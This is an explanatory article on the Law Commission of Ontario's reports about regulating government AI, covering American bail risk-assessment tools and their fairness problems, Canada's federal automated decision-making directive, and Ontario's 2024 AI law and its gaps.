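# The Law Commission of Ontario's reports on regulating artificial intelligence

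## The commission and its 2020 study of American bail algorithms

The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) is an independent Canadian agency that studies Ontario's laws and recommends changes to them. It dates from 2008 and is based at Osgoode Hall Law School, part of York University in Toronto. Its work on artificial intelligence (AI) began with roundtables and workshops in 2018 and 2019. Its first full paper on the subject, published in October 2020, examined software that American courts use when deciding whether an accused person waits for trial at home or in jail.

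### What the commission is and how it works

The commission has a small staff. According to the Law Commission of Ontario's *Our Team* (2025), they work under a Board of Governors whose past and present members include deputy attorneys general, law deans and judges of the Ontario Court of Appeal. *Regulating AI* (Thomas, Chochla and Lindsay, 2021) lists the commission's funders as the Law Foundation of Ontario, the Law Society of Ontario (which regulates the province's lawyers), Osgoode Hall and York University, with no government ministry among them.

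An LCO project usually opens with an issue paper or consultation paper, which lays out a legal problem and asks questions about it. Lawyers, officials, community groups and members of the public respond. Sometimes an interim report follows, and then a final report with recommendations. The review of Ontario's Provincial Offences Act was typical, with a consultation paper in November 2009, an interim report in March 2011 and a final report in August 2011. The 2020 bail paper was an issue paper, the first stage of this process. The commission's final recommendations on AI in criminal justice came six years later.

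The LCO's reports are not binding. Only a legislature can change a statute, and neither the provincial nor the federal government has to act on a report or even reply to it. The commission relies on its access and its reputation for careful work. It says that its reports have led to amendments and that judges cite them.

### The legal background

Canada's constitution divides responsibility for bail between the federal and provincial governments. Parliament makes criminal law and procedure, so the bail rules are in the federal Criminal Code. Barnhorst (2025), a former senior lawyer at the federal Department of Justice, proposes reforming bail by amending that Code. Ontario runs most of the policing, courts and prosecutions in the province. It could therefore buy a scoring tool for its courthouses or keep one out, but it could not change the legal test for bail that a judge applies to the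 score.

The LCO refers to three bodies of law throughout its work. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, part of the constitution, binds governments and police. It protects liberty and equality and guarantees that no one is denied reasonable bail without just cause. Ontario's Human Rights Code is a provincial statute that forbids government and private businesses from discriminating on grounds such as race and disability. Procedural fairness requires public decision-makers to give the people they affect notice, a hearing and, often, reasons.

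In *Harnessing the Power of AI Technology*, a commentary on the 2020 paper, the legal scholars Silver and Christian (2020) explain that the LCO used "AI" for methods that learn from performing tasks, such as machine learning and facial recognition, and extended the term to the habits of their designers and the industry behind them. An automated decision-making (ADM) system is software that makes an official decision or helps a person make it, whether or not it learns anything. ADM is the more important term for bail, because the best-known American bail tool is closer to a points sheet than to a system that learns.

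### How a record becomes a score, and a score a decision

That tool is the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, which researchers built with money from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, an American philanthropy. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Research Summary* (2021), they used about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions and then tested the tool on another 500,000. The PSA uses nine facts from administrative records, including the person's age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent and whether another charge was already pending. The other six concern past convictions, time behind bars and missed court dates. The tool produces separate scores for missing court, a new arrest and a new arrest for violence before trial.

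Such a tool gives each fact a numerical weight, as The Appeal's *Risk assessment explained* describes, and adds the weights up. Suppose a pending charge counts for one point, any past conviction for one, and a recently missed court date for two. A man with all three has four points. The developers then check how many past defendants with four points missed court. If 30 in 100 did, that rate is all the man's score means. The free-market think tank R Street Institute's *Tools for safe and smart bail system changes* favours the tools, and says that their predictions are not individual but compare one person's history with the histories of earlier people.

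People in court tend to overlook the distinction. Silver and Christian cite the criminologist Kelly Hannah-Moffat, who found that lawyers and probation officers read a high score as a fact about the individual, when it shows that the person resembles a group.

The 30 per cent figure does not determine what a judge should do. For that, a jurisdiction needs what Americans call a release matrix, a grid that matches ranges of scores to release with no conditions, release with supervision, or detention. Somebody has to decide whether 30 per cent is high, and whether a high score calls for a text-message reminder or detention. The LCO stressed this point. The paper's executive summary, excerpted in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw's *Artificial Intelligence and Law Reform* (2021), calls the cut-off between low, medium and high "an explicit policy choice, not a statistical or technical outcome".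 A matrix also has to comply with the constitution, the bail statute and the case law, and it has to account for which services exist locally, because assigning supervision is of little use in a town with no supervisor.

The judge still makes the final decision, at least formally. The LCO worried about automation bias, the human tendency to trust whatever a machine produces. A judge with many cases to hear and a sheet marked "high" risk has little reason to examine the assumptions behind that rating.

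### Why reformers wanted the tools, and why many gave them up

In much of the United States, a court sets bail as a sum of money, and an accused person who cannot pay it stays in jail, whatever danger they pose. The Arnold Foundation wanted to move courts away from basing decisions on defendants' means, and was also motivated by racial disparity. Nye Thomas, the LCO's executive director, told Law Times in *AI use in U.S. criminal justice reinforced racialized decision-making* that the algorithms' promoters hoped to expose and reduce the subjective judgments that had led courts to treat African Americans more harshly than whites, and that they had neither a law-and-order agenda nor a cost-cutting one.

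The idea spread quickly, and Human Rights Watch's *What is pretrial incarceration and what are its negative impacts?* reports that nearly all the American bail reforms then in force or under discussion replaced money bail with some form of risk assessment. The LCO chose bail tools for its first study because they were so widely used. Its *Project Purpose* calls them probably the most widely implemented algorithmic decision tool in criminal proceedings anywhere. They also had a long enough record for others to learn from.

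The controversy had begun in 2016, when journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool used in Broward County, Florida. According to EPIC, an American privacy group, they found that the tool labelled Black defendants future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants, and that only 20 per cent of the people it marked for future violence went on to commit any. Civil rights organisations came to oppose such tools in general. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments* urged jurisdictions to reconsider using them at all.

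The most important defection was by the Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform group that had once supported the tools. The LCO quoted its new position, that they "can no longer be a part of our solution" for equitable pretrial justice. A month after the LCO's paper appeared, the group gave its reasons at length in *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020). The paper puts the predictive accuracy of the PSA's missed-court score at 0.644, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. On the usual reading of that scale, a randomly chosen defendant who missed court has a worse score than a randomly chosen defendant who did not about 64 times in 100. The group also objected that the score counts both a person who could not get to the courthouse and a person who fled as failures to appear.

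That same month, California voters rejected Proposition 25. It would have ended cash bail in the state and had each of its 58 counties choose an algorithm to advise its judges, as Local News Matters' *Replacing cash bail* (2020) explained before the vote. The result is poor evidence of what the public thought of algorithms, because the bail industry had led the campaign to stop the law and a "no" vote was also a vote to keep cash bail. The vote also did not remove the algorithms that courts already had. Vice's *California bill would mandate crime prediction algorithms instead of cash bail* reported that courts in at least 49 counties had one, though no law yet required its use, and that some places disregarded theirs completely.

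### Biased data and two meanings of "fair"

The Law Commission of Ontario's *The Rise and Fall of Algorithms in American Criminal Justice* (2020) sets out ten issues for Canadian policymakers, the first of which is "bias in, bias out". Developers build bail algorithms from records of arrests, convictions and jail terms. If police stop one community more often than another for the same conduct, the records show more crime there, and that difference affects the scores of later defendants. Leaving race out of the formula does not solve this, because a criminal record can act as a proxy for race. Black and Indigenous people are over-represented in Ontario's courts and jails, and the LCO thought the danger there serious enough to expect challenges under the Charter's guarantees of liberty and equality.

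The next issue is the "metrics of fairness". The company behind COMPAS replied to ProPublica's story that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for a Black defendant as for a white one. ProPublica and the company could both be right, as a hypothetical numerical example shows.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each are released before trial. In group A, 500 people have a new arrest before their trial date, and in group B, 300 do. A tool scores each person "high" or "low". It is equally accurate for both groups in the sense that, in each group, 60 per cent of people with a high score and 20 per cent of people with a low score have a new arrest.

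| Constructed example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest before trial | 500 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
| High scorers with a new arrest | 450 of 750 (60%) | 150 of 250 (60%) |
| Low scorers with a new arrest | 50 of 250 (20%) | 150 of 750 (20%) |
| False alarms: high scorers among people with no new arrest | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| Misses: low scorers among people with a new arrest | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

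A "high" score indicates the same likelihood of arrest for a person from either group. But among people who were not later arrested, 60 per cent of those in group A had a high score and might have gone to jail because of it, compared with 14 per cent in group B. Among people who were later arrested, those in group A were much less likely to have had a low score.

No programming slip causes this. Write *p* for the share of a group with a new arrest, *v* for the share of high scorers with a new arrest, and *t* for the share of people with a new arrest who had a high score. The false-alarm rate is then

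*t* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*.

The false-alarm rate is 0.9 × 1 × 0.67, or 0.60, for group A and 0.5 × 0.43 × 0.67, or 0.14, for group B. If *v* is the same for both groups and *p* is not, the false-alarm rates can match only if the tool catches a smaller share of actual rearrests in the group with the higher rearrest rate. The conflict disappears only when the groups have the same rearrest rate or the tool never raises a false alarm.

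Equalising the false-alarm rates would make the "low" label mean a different level of risk in each group. If a court moved people in group A from "high" to "low" at random until the group's false-alarm rate fell to 14 per cent, it would move about 571 people. The "low" label would then cover about 821 people in group A, 48 per cent of whom would have a new arrest, compared with 20 per cent of those labelled "low" in group B.

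So a developer has to choose which kind of equality to keep, and the LCO argued that this choice determines whether a tool counts as discriminatory or race-neutral. The developer can't use mathematics to make that choice or to explain the gap between 500 and 300. If group A simply has more police officers on its streets, an "equally accurate" tool is equally accurate at predicting arrests, and people in group A are arrested more often and then rated as higher risk because of those arrests.

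### Secrecy and the right to answer

An accused person who wants to contest a score needs to know what went into it. Silver and Christian divide the LCO's transparency concern into the data behind the tool, the weight the formula gives each item, and the possibility that an item or combination of items is a proxy for race or poverty. Private vendors often treat all of this as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a Wisconsin sentence for which the judge had relied on a COMPAS score, and asked to see how the software worked. The company refused, and the court upheld the refusal.

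Silver and Christian expect Canadian courts to be less accommodating. They cite *May v. Ferndale Institution* (2005), in which the Supreme Court of Canada sided with prisoners who wanted the scoring details of a computerised security rating. The precedent supports their view, though perhaps less than they suggest, because the federal prison service owned the rating scale and the judges did not have to weigh a vendor's commercial secret against a prisoner's liberty.

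Even with full disclosure, few accused people could find a statistician, let alone pay one, before a bail hearing, which is short and comes soon after arrest. Thomas told Law Times that the American predictions were "very, very difficult to challenge" and that courts had brought in the systems without procedures for challenging them. In Canada, the legal questions would include the right to a lawyer when an official scores someone, disclosure, and whether the score is admissible as evidence. The LCO concluded that individual lawsuits could not settle such questions one at a time, and it built on that conclusion in its 2021 and 2022 reports to argue for general legislation.

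### The case for the tools, and the LCO's answer

The LCO acknowledged that judges' bail decisions can rest on intuition and personal preference. The strongest argument for the tools is that a formula gives two people with the same record the same score, whichever judge hears the case. A published formula can also be inspected, unlike a judge's intuition. Supporters add that the tools work. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023), studies have generally confirmed the accuracy of such models before trial, including a statewide study of the PSA in Kentucky.

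The Arnold Foundation, which supported the PSA's development, also funded some of that evidence, the Kentucky research by DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues (2020) in *Public safety assessment*. The findings may still be right, and they may be consistent with the critics' figure of 0.644, because a tool can predict better than chance and still be wrong very often. Neither side's figure shows whether judges do better with the score than without it, which a court would need to know before buying such a tool.

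In reply to the consistency argument, the LCO said that a tool can be consistently unfair, and that governments risked adopting "unproven and under-evaluated technologies too quickly" to fix problems with deep social roots. It asked for disclosure rules, due-process protections, independent scrutiny and the participation of affected communities to be in place before any tool reached a Canadian courtroom, but not for a permanent ban. The cash-bail argument is weaker in Ontario. In *R. v. Antic* (2017) the Supreme Court of Canada held that courts should resort to cash bail only in exceptional circumstances, so the province has much less of the problem that led American reformers to turn to algorithms.

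Silver and Christian thought the commission had been too polite. They argued that most of its ten issues concern how to run a tool properly and skip over why a justice system should want one. Thomas had told Law Times that Canada's adoption of the tools was "not inevitable", and the paper closes with the most important question about bail algorithms, whether Canada needs a moratorium, but leaves it open, as is normal for an issue paper.

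### Where the tools stand now

American courts still use algorithmic risk assessments. In *AI in Criminal Justice*, Wroblewski (March 2026) lists them among the tools that courts routinely use, along with language models that summarise records and draft documents. The "fall" in the LCO's title describes the tools' standing among reformers better than their use.

*AI and the Assessment of Risk in Bail, Sentencing and Recidivism* (D'Andrea and Christian, 2025), an issue paper for the LCO's later criminal justice project, found no AI-enabled risk tools in Canada's criminal justice system but called it certain that someone would propose them. The finding depends on what counts as "AI-enabled". Canadian prisons and probation offices have scored people for years, and in 2018 the forensic psychologist Stephen Wormith told CBA National's *Automating justice* that the traditional tools mostly involve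 no automation beyond entering and totalling scores. The PSA, which applies fixed weights to nine facts, does little more than that.

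## Rules for government AI: the reports of 2021 and 2022

If lawsuits cannot settle how governments should use these systems, legislatures have to. *Regulating AI*, which the LCO published in April 2021, addresses what they should put in the statute. It covers software that public bodies use in any field, from welfare to child protection, but does not cover private companies. Thomas and colleagues organised the paper as a series of choices for governments and gave the LCO's own answer to most of them.

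### What counts as AI, and what counts as a decision

New York City's Automated Decisions Task Force had already tried to define these systems, but its members could not agree on a definition, or even on whether it should be broad or narrow. Some feared that a broad definition would cover internet searches and spreadsheets. An expert group advising the European Commission needed six pages to define AI.

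The Canadian government defined the software by what it does. Its rules cover "any technology that either assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers". That would include the PSA, the American bail tool, which a definition limited to machine learning would leave out.

With this approach, the difficulty becomes defining "decision". Federal officials gave the LCO a scale of what software can do for an official, from presenting relevant information to making the final decision. In between, it matches records from different sources or produces scores and predictions. Fraud detection and child-protection tools work this way, and the LCO insisted that any definition include matching and scoring, even though they sound like clerical help. It also cited legal scholar Teresa Scassa's warning that governments do many things that affect people without formally deciding anything about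 them.

The LCO answered the objection that AI is too hard to define in legislation by arguing that lawmakers often write definitions for fast-changing fields. It accepted that a definition might be too broad or go out of date, but thought the risk manageable. Federal experience supports this view. Departments have worked under the broad definition since 2020, though they needed help with it. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that an administrative decision is any decision that could affect legal rights, privileges or interests. A broad definition also does less harm if systems that hardly affect anyone carry few duties, as under the federal rules.

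### How the Federal Directive works

Those rules are the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (the Federal Directive). The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, and its directives bind departments. This one took effect in April 2019, and departments had to comply from April 2020.

Before a department launches a system, a senior official has to complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. In 2021 it had about 60 questions. Some concern the people affected, such as whether they are particularly vulnerable and whether the decision's effects are reversible. Others concern the software, such as whether the algorithm is a trade secret and whether a human can override it. The questionnaire converts the answers into an impact level from I to IV, and the department must publish the result. These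 are some of the duties at each level, as they stood after amendments in 2023:

| Level | Likely impact | Expert review before launch | Who may make the final decision | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; brief and reversible | None | Software or a human | None |
| II | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | At least one expert | Software or a human | None |
| III | High; ongoing and hard to reverse | At least one expert | A human | Head of the department |
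| IV | Very high; irreversible | At least two experts | A human | Treasury Board |

At every level, the department must also test for unintended bias before launch, monitor results afterwards, consult its lawyers, and tell people about any existing way to challenge a decision.

The LCO preferred this to the European Commission's 2020 proposal, which had only two categories and imposed new legal duties only on "high-risk" systems. Critics of that proposal had asked who would decide which systems were low-risk and what would protect people from them. The LCO supported matching duties to risk if every system had some baseline duties and governments published their risk ratings. Publishing the ratings matters because each department rates its own systems, and a lower rating means less work.

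### What the Directive left out

The Directive's most serious weakness was its legal status. As Scassa put it, directives "do not create actionable rights for individuals or organizations". The Treasury Board can penalise a department that skips its assessment, but a person whose application that department refused cannot sue under the Directive.

The Directive also covered only part of government. In 2021 it applied to administrative decisions about clients of external services and exempted national security systems. The LCO concluded that a federal body could probably adopt predictive policing, facial recognition or bail scoring without having to comply. Law360 Canada's *Report calls for proactive regulation to address government AI accountability gap* (2021) reported the LCO's finding that the Directive was the only framework of its kind in the country. Because the provinces had no equivalent,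 hundreds or even thousands of police services, hospitals, school boards and other bodies could use the most controversial tools without any dedicated rules.

Thomas and colleagues also found weaknesses in how the Directive treated the systems it did cover. The Directive referred to procedural fairness and "applicable" laws, but did not expressly require compliance with the Charter or human rights legislation. The LCO admitted that such a clause might be legally unnecessary, since those laws already bind the government, but wanted it so that departments would have to assess their compliance and publish the assessment. The expert reviewers could also be government employees, so the Directive allowed independent review but did not guarantee it.

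### The LCO's framework

Many governments and companies preferred voluntary guidelines. By April 2020, the German group AlgorithmWatch had listed more than 160 sets of principles and guidelines. The LCO objected that guidelines can tell an agency to use AI lawfully without naming any law, and that nobody can enforce them. It preferred the approach of Washington State's House Bill 1655, which would have imposed detailed statutory duties on state agencies.

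The LCO proposed a "mixed model", with only some of the rules in statute. Legislation would set the basic duties for all public bodies, and separate rules would cover particular settings, such as the use of AI evidence in court. Officials would use standards and best practices for matters such as data quality and purchasing.

The legislation would require a public register of AI systems. Ontario already had an online catalogue, which in March 2021 described eight tools, including a COVID-19 screening questionnaire for people entering courthouses. The LCO wanted registration to be mandatory across the provincial government. For systems with significant effects, it wanted agencies to disclose the training data, the factors and their weights, the thresholds for each score, and the test results. The LCO reported that many officials feared people would use such details to game a system, but it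 still favoured broad disclosure of data. The officials' point is strongest for fraud detection, where dishonest applicants could use a published threshold to avoid being flagged.

Each agency would also have to complete a detailed public impact assessment, including an assurance that the system complied with the Charter and human rights law. Data standards would help agencies find and reduce discrimination in the records the system used. Regular audits would test the system for accuracy, effectiveness and bias, and the evaluators would include data scientists, lawyers and people from the communities most affected.

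Independent oversight would cover both individual systems and the government's use of AI as a whole. A person whose application was wrongly refused may not know that the same error affected a thousand others. The LCO did not decide whether a privacy commissioner, a human rights commission or a new body should provide this oversight. It was also vague about remedies, calling for "meaningful" ones but finding few laws or guidelines anywhere that spelled them out.

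### Whether binding rules slow useful systems

Opponents of detailed regulation argued that it would discourage investment and that the technology would soon outgrow it. In a 2020 memorandum, the White House told American agencies to avoid "a precautionary approach" to AI. The LCO replied that clear rules help officials who want to use AI by letting them know in advance what a court will expect of them. In Canadian Lawyer's *The train is coming*, Nye Thomas said that Canada still had a chance to write rules before AI spread through its public institutions.

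*Accountable AI* (2022), published a year later, gives the best evidence for the LCO's reply. It describes Robodebt in Australia, MiDAS in Michigan and SyRI in the Netherlands, which all searched large amounts of government data for irregularities in benefit or unemployment insurance records. All three caused serious harm, and the governments reformed or cancelled them after legal challenges. The LCO put the cost of the Australian class action at US$1.7 billion.

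These cases show that a bad system can do far more damage than a delayed one, but not how many good systems a mandatory assessment would delay, or for how long. Thomas and colleagues had offered no estimate. Scaling duties to impact answers part of the objection, since a courthouse screening questionnaire would need little paperwork. For a high-impact system, the delay is partly intended, to give the department time to find errors before the public does.

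### Why rules before launch are not enough

While the LCO was working on the second report, Ontario was developing its own policy. In May 2021 the province opened a consultation on a framework for "Trustworthy AI", a label governments use for policies that promise lawful, beneficial and accountable AI. It made three commitments: "No AI in secret", AI that Ontarians can trust, and AI that serves all of them. Draft principles followed, with a revised version in January 2022.

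The LCO welcomed the commitments but noted that their legal status and enforceability were unsettled. The first nine of its 19 recommendations concern this framework. The LCO called on Ontario to put it in legislation, extend it to municipalities, agencies, courts and tribunals, and write a separate framework for criminal justice. It also recommended that the province not deploy high-risk AI until the main framework was ready. Recommendations 10 and 11 largely repeat the regime from *Regulating AI*, with an added duty to measure and correct bias. The other eight deal mainly with challenges to AI-assisted decisions and the law that courts and tribunals would apply.

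Those eight were necessary because an assessment before launch examines a system in general. It might find that a program matches tax and benefit records correctly 99 times in 100, but the person whose records are mismatched still needs someone to correct the file. The LCO argued that regulation would not provide real accountability unless people could realistically challenge decisions and obtain remedies. It also warned that challenges would be so expensive and technical that perhaps only the best-resourced litigants could bring them. The remedies depend on the rules before launch because a public register and published test results give claimants evidence they could not otherwise get.

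### What a right to contest requires

Some scholars have proposed a stand-alone right to contest an AI decision, but a legal right alone would not be enough. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), writing about American government decisions, note that people may know too little about the system, the technology may be too opaque to explain, and the right to challenge decisions may be weak in law or in practice. So a person needs to know that software played a part and to get an explanation specific enough to answer. Someone with the power to change the result then has to hear that answer soon enough for it to matter.

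The Washington bill shows what such a right could look like in a statute. An agency would have had to explain its decision and suspend it immediately if it affected a legal right, duty or privilege. A human could then have reversed it on appeal. People injured by a serious breach could have gone to court to have a benefit restored.

The LCO decided not to recommend a stand-alone right to contest for Ontario. It thought too many legal, technical and practical questions remained open, and that regulation, human rights and administrative law were more urgent. The decision is defensible, since such a right is of little use to people who do not know an algorithm was involved. But it left the call for "meaningful remedies" without the detail in the Washington bill.

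### Adapting human rights and administrative law

A person making a claim under Ontario's Human Rights Code can rarely show from one refused application that a system disadvantages disabled people or a racial group. They need the results for many applicants, which the government holds. The LCO concluded that Ontario's human rights framework was insufficient for government AI, and recommended a provincial strategy to decide how to measure bias, what evidence a claimant needs and whether the Code's remedies are adequate. The strategy would also include a human rights impact assessment, which the LCO and the Ontario Human Rights Commission published in 2024.

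In administrative law, a court reviewing an official's decision asks whether the process was fair and the result reasonable, and it usually looks to the official's reasons. If the official relied on a score that nobody can explain, the court has little to review. The LCO recommended an Ontario version of the Federal Directive that would address what notice people should receive, what counts as a reason from an AI system, and how to judge whether an AI-assisted decision is reasonable. It had criticised the federal version for lacking the force of law, so it wanted legislation as well.

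The LCO left most of these questions for officials, judges, lawyers and technologists to work out together. It also quoted the American scholars Danielle Citron and Ryan Calo, who doubt that existing law can simply adapt. In their view, agencies that automate "throw away expertise and discretion with both hands", the qualities for which legislatures gave them their powers.

### Liability after the 2019 statute

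A successful appeal may restore a benefit without covering the rent arrears that built up in the meantime. A person might sue the government for negligence to recover that loss, but Ontario's Crown Liability and Proceedings Act, 2019 limits such claims. According to the Mondaq article *Negligence claims aimed at core government policy decisions are insulated from liability*, the Ontario Court of Appeal held in *Cirillo v. Ontario* (2021) that core policy decisions are immune from negligence liability, and that the Act codified the existing common law on this point without substantially changing it.

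The LCO's sixteenth recommendation is that the province remain liable for negligence in developing, deploying and relying on AI, and not use the Act to block negligence claims. Legal IT Insider's *Law Commission of Ontario AI report demands government accountability* called this the recommendation that "jumps out". The Act looks less threatening to such claims in light of *Cirillo*, since courts had long allowed people to sue over careless execution of a policy.

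AI, however, makes the line between policy and execution harder to draw. Deciding to use software to look for benefit fraud is clearly policy and loading the wrong data file is execution, but a threshold that flags every file scoring above 70 could be either. The LCO called such thresholds policy choices in its 2020 paper, and a government lawyer could use that description to argue for immunity.

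### A constructed example: a refused benefit

The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) says its 2020 workshops with provincial officials used a hypothetical case about eligibility for social benefits. The following case is also hypothetical. Maria applies for social assistance of $900 a month in Ontario in 2022. A ministry program compares her file with payroll records, confuses her with another woman of the same name, and flags her for undeclared income. A caseworker trusts the flag and refuses the application. Five months pass before anyone corrects the mistake, and by then Maria has lost $4,500 in benefits and her apartment.

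Under the law at the time, procedural fairness entitled Maria to know the ministry's case against her and to respond. But no dedicated provincial rule required the ministry to mention the program, so it could have told her only that she had undeclared income. She could have requested her records under Ontario's freedom of information law, if she had thought to ask. Under the LCO's proposals, she would have found the program on a public register, along with its impact assessment and test results. The new provincial directive would also have specified how much the ministry had to tell her about the program's role in her case.

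Maria could already have appealed to Ontario's Social Benefits Tribunal and won by proving that the wages belonged to someone else. But she might have won without learning about the program, which would have kept mixing up other people with the same name. A discrimination claim would have been harder. She would have had to show that the program made more mistakes with names common in certain ethnic communities, and only the ministry could calculate those error rates. The LCO's mandatory audits could have produced them, and an independent overseer could have had the other files corrected.

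The tribunal could have restored her benefit. To recover anything for the apartment, she would have had to prove that the ministry was negligent and defeat the argument that its matching method was a policy decision immune from liability. The LCO's recommendation would have removed the immunity argument, but she would still have had to prove negligence. Nor would it have covered her rent during the five months. The automatic suspension in the Washington bill might have done so if it had applied to new applicants.

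### Changes to the Directive, and a framework for tribunals

The federal government has since closed some of the gaps the LCO identified. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* announced the changes from its third review, which took effect in April 2023. The Directive now covers assessments related to a decision as well as the decision itself, which makes it harder to argue that a score falls outside the rules. Its scope section no longer limits it to external services or expressly exempts national security systems. Departments must test the underlying model as well as the data for bias, and must publish an expert review, or a summary of it, before launch. If a higher-impact system contributes to the refusal of a benefit, the department must give the person a plain-language explanation with the decision. According to AGORA's unofficial copy,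 *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)*, departments had until April 2024 to bring older systems into line with the main new duties.

Other gaps remained in the 2023 text. Its list of requirements did not mention the Charter or human rights legislation, government experts could act as reviewers, and the penalties were internal.

A fourth review began in 2024. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed that a senior official approve a summary of how each system meets the requirements and send it to the Secretariat before launch. The Secretariat could then catch a missing or careless assessment, but refused applicants would gain no new rights. The Secretariat planned to publish the amendments in late spring 2025, and The Button Newsletter later advised public servants about a June 2026 compliance deadline.

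The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) has returned to the tribunals that hear cases like Maria's. In September 2026, it named Jake Okechukwu Effoduh, a law professor at Toronto Metropolitan University, to draft an algorithmic accountability framework for the province's administrative justice system (*Announcing the Inaugural Raj Anand LCO Access to Justice Research Fellow*, 2026). Effoduh will concentrate on the Social Benefits Tribunal, the Human Rights Tribunal of Ontario and the Landlord and Tenant Board, and will draw on the experience of people who appear before them. The LCO describes the planned framework as practical guidance, so it will bind a tribunal only if the province or the tribunal adopts it.

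## Human rights assessment and Ontario's AI law, 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, two years after *Accountable AI* called for legislation, Ontario's legislature passed Bill 194, the province's first law on public-sector AI. The law, titled the *Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024* (Government of Ontario, 2024), has one schedule that creates the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act (EDSTA), which deals with cyber security, AI and children's data. Another schedule amends the province's freedom of information and privacy statute.

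### What Bill 194 requires and what it leaves to cabinet

EDSTA can apply to ministries, municipalities, school boards, children's aid societies and other public bodies. Section 5 requires a public body to tell the public about its use of AI, develop an "accountability framework", manage the risks, follow any specific requirements and avoid prohibited uses. Section 6 also requires it to disclose information and have a person oversee the system.

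Almost all of this depends on regulations, which the provincial cabinet makes without a vote in the legislature. The duties apply only to the bodies that cabinet names, in the circumstances it describes, so a hospital administrator could not tell from the Act alone whether the hospital had any AI duties. Cabinet also decides what the public is told, what an accountability framework contains and which uses are prohibited.

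Two other sections limit how much the duties could help someone like Maria, the hypothetical benefits applicant. Under section 13, a decision remains valid even if the public body broke the Act in making it. Under section 12, the Act creates no duty of care that she could sue under, though it does not remove any duty that the courts already recognise.

### The LCO's amendments and the Act as passed

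The Law Commission of Ontario's *Submission To Government of Ontario Bill 194 Consultations* (2024), from June of that year, made 11 recommendations. The LCO's main objection was to how much the bill left to regulations. Nothing guaranteed that cabinet would cover the missing subjects, and Ontarians might have no chance to review its choices. The province's own Trustworthy AI framework had promised a process for challenging AI decisions, and the bill had none. The LCO wanted minimum duties in the statute itself:

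| Subject | What the LCO sought in June 2024 | EDSTA as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights and procedural fairness | Both in the preamble, beside privacy | Privacy only |
| Criminal justice | Police, courts and tribunals in the definition of a public body | Not added |
| Public disclosure | A mandatory online register, including impact assessments | Public information as regulations require; no register |
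| Notice to individuals | Notice of AI use and of the right to contest it; sometimes a human decision instead | Disclosure as regulations require; no right to contest |
| Impact assessment | Mandatory, covering privacy, human rights and procedural fairness | An accountability framework with no set content |
| Prohibited uses | Public consultation on what to ban or treat as high-risk | Cabinet may ban uses; no bans in the Act and no duty to consult |
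| Oversight | A provincial commissioner or officer, and a responsible official in each body | A person in each body, where regulations require it |
| High-risk systems | None before the rules are ready; no exemption for older systems | Nothing on either point |
| Review of the law | Within two years | None |

The legislature adopted none of these changes. The bill's only provision that partly matched one of them provided for a person to oversee AI inside each public body, and it was already in the bill before the LCO commented.

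The LCO named uses of AI that might be banned, including facial recognition for surveillance, emotion recognition and predictive policing (software that forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it). It did not recommend definite bans, because it thought the public should take part in the decision and because American rules on police facial recognition had shown how complicated the subject was.

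A second version of the Law Commission of Ontario's *Submission To Government of Ontario Bill 194 Consultations* (2024), sent to a legislative committee on November 15, proposed exact statutory wording. It would have applied section 5 to every public body that used AI, without requiring cabinet to name them first. It would also have created an AI Commissioner, chosen by an all-party panel and answerable to the legislature. The bill became law ten days later. The LCO's draft left the risk categories to regulations, so the LCO accepted that a statute could not contain every detail, but it disagreed with the province over how much the statute should guarantee before those regulations were made.

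Other public watchdogs had similar concerns. The Ontario Human Rights Commission (2024) asked the same committee to embed human rights principles in the public sector's use of AI. After the bill passed, Patricia Kosseim, the province's privacy commissioner, criticised it for lacking transparency and explicit independent oversight (Singh, 2024).

The criminal justice gap in EDSTA is less clear than the LCO suggested. The Act takes its definition of a public body from two freedom of information statutes, and the LCO read that definition as excluding police, courts and tribunals. But the municipal statute includes police boards as institutions, and the Ontario Provincial Police is part of a ministry, so Cabinet could probably bring police under section 5 by regulation. Until it does, a police service can adopt facial recognition without any AI duty under the Act, which was the LCO's practical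 concern. In 2026, the LCO again called for amendments on criminal justice.

### What is in force

EDSTA came into force in January 2025, according to the OECD's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2026), a policy database entry from September 2026. The entry describes the AI part of the Act as a definition of an AI system and powers to make regulations. Cabinet's first regulations under the Act, filed in March 2026, cover cyber security and digital technology for people under 18. The law firm Hicks Morley's *Human Resources Legislative Update* (2026) noted that none covered AI. In September, the OECD entry still described further rules as conditional on approval. The duties in sections 5 and 6 do not apply to any public body until a regulation names the bodies they cover.

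The OECD entry also justifies this design on the grounds that a general statute lasts while the government refines the detailed requirements as technology changes. That is a good reason to put details in regulations, but a weak one for having no AI regulations nearly two years after the Act passed. In April 2026, Christopher Parsons of the privacy commissioner's office called the law "no more than an empty shell", as Urosevic (2026) reported in *Ontario's AI Law is an 'empty shell', privacy watchdog warns*.

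*Human Rights AI Impact Assessment Backgrounder* (Lindsay and Thomas, 2025) describes the province's internal rules, the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive, dated December 1, 2024. Officials must explain why they are using AI, assess the risks, plan how to control them and report on the results. The directive does not explicitly require an impact assessment. As an internal instrument, it also has the same weakness the LCO found in the Federal Directive.

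### How the human rights assessment works

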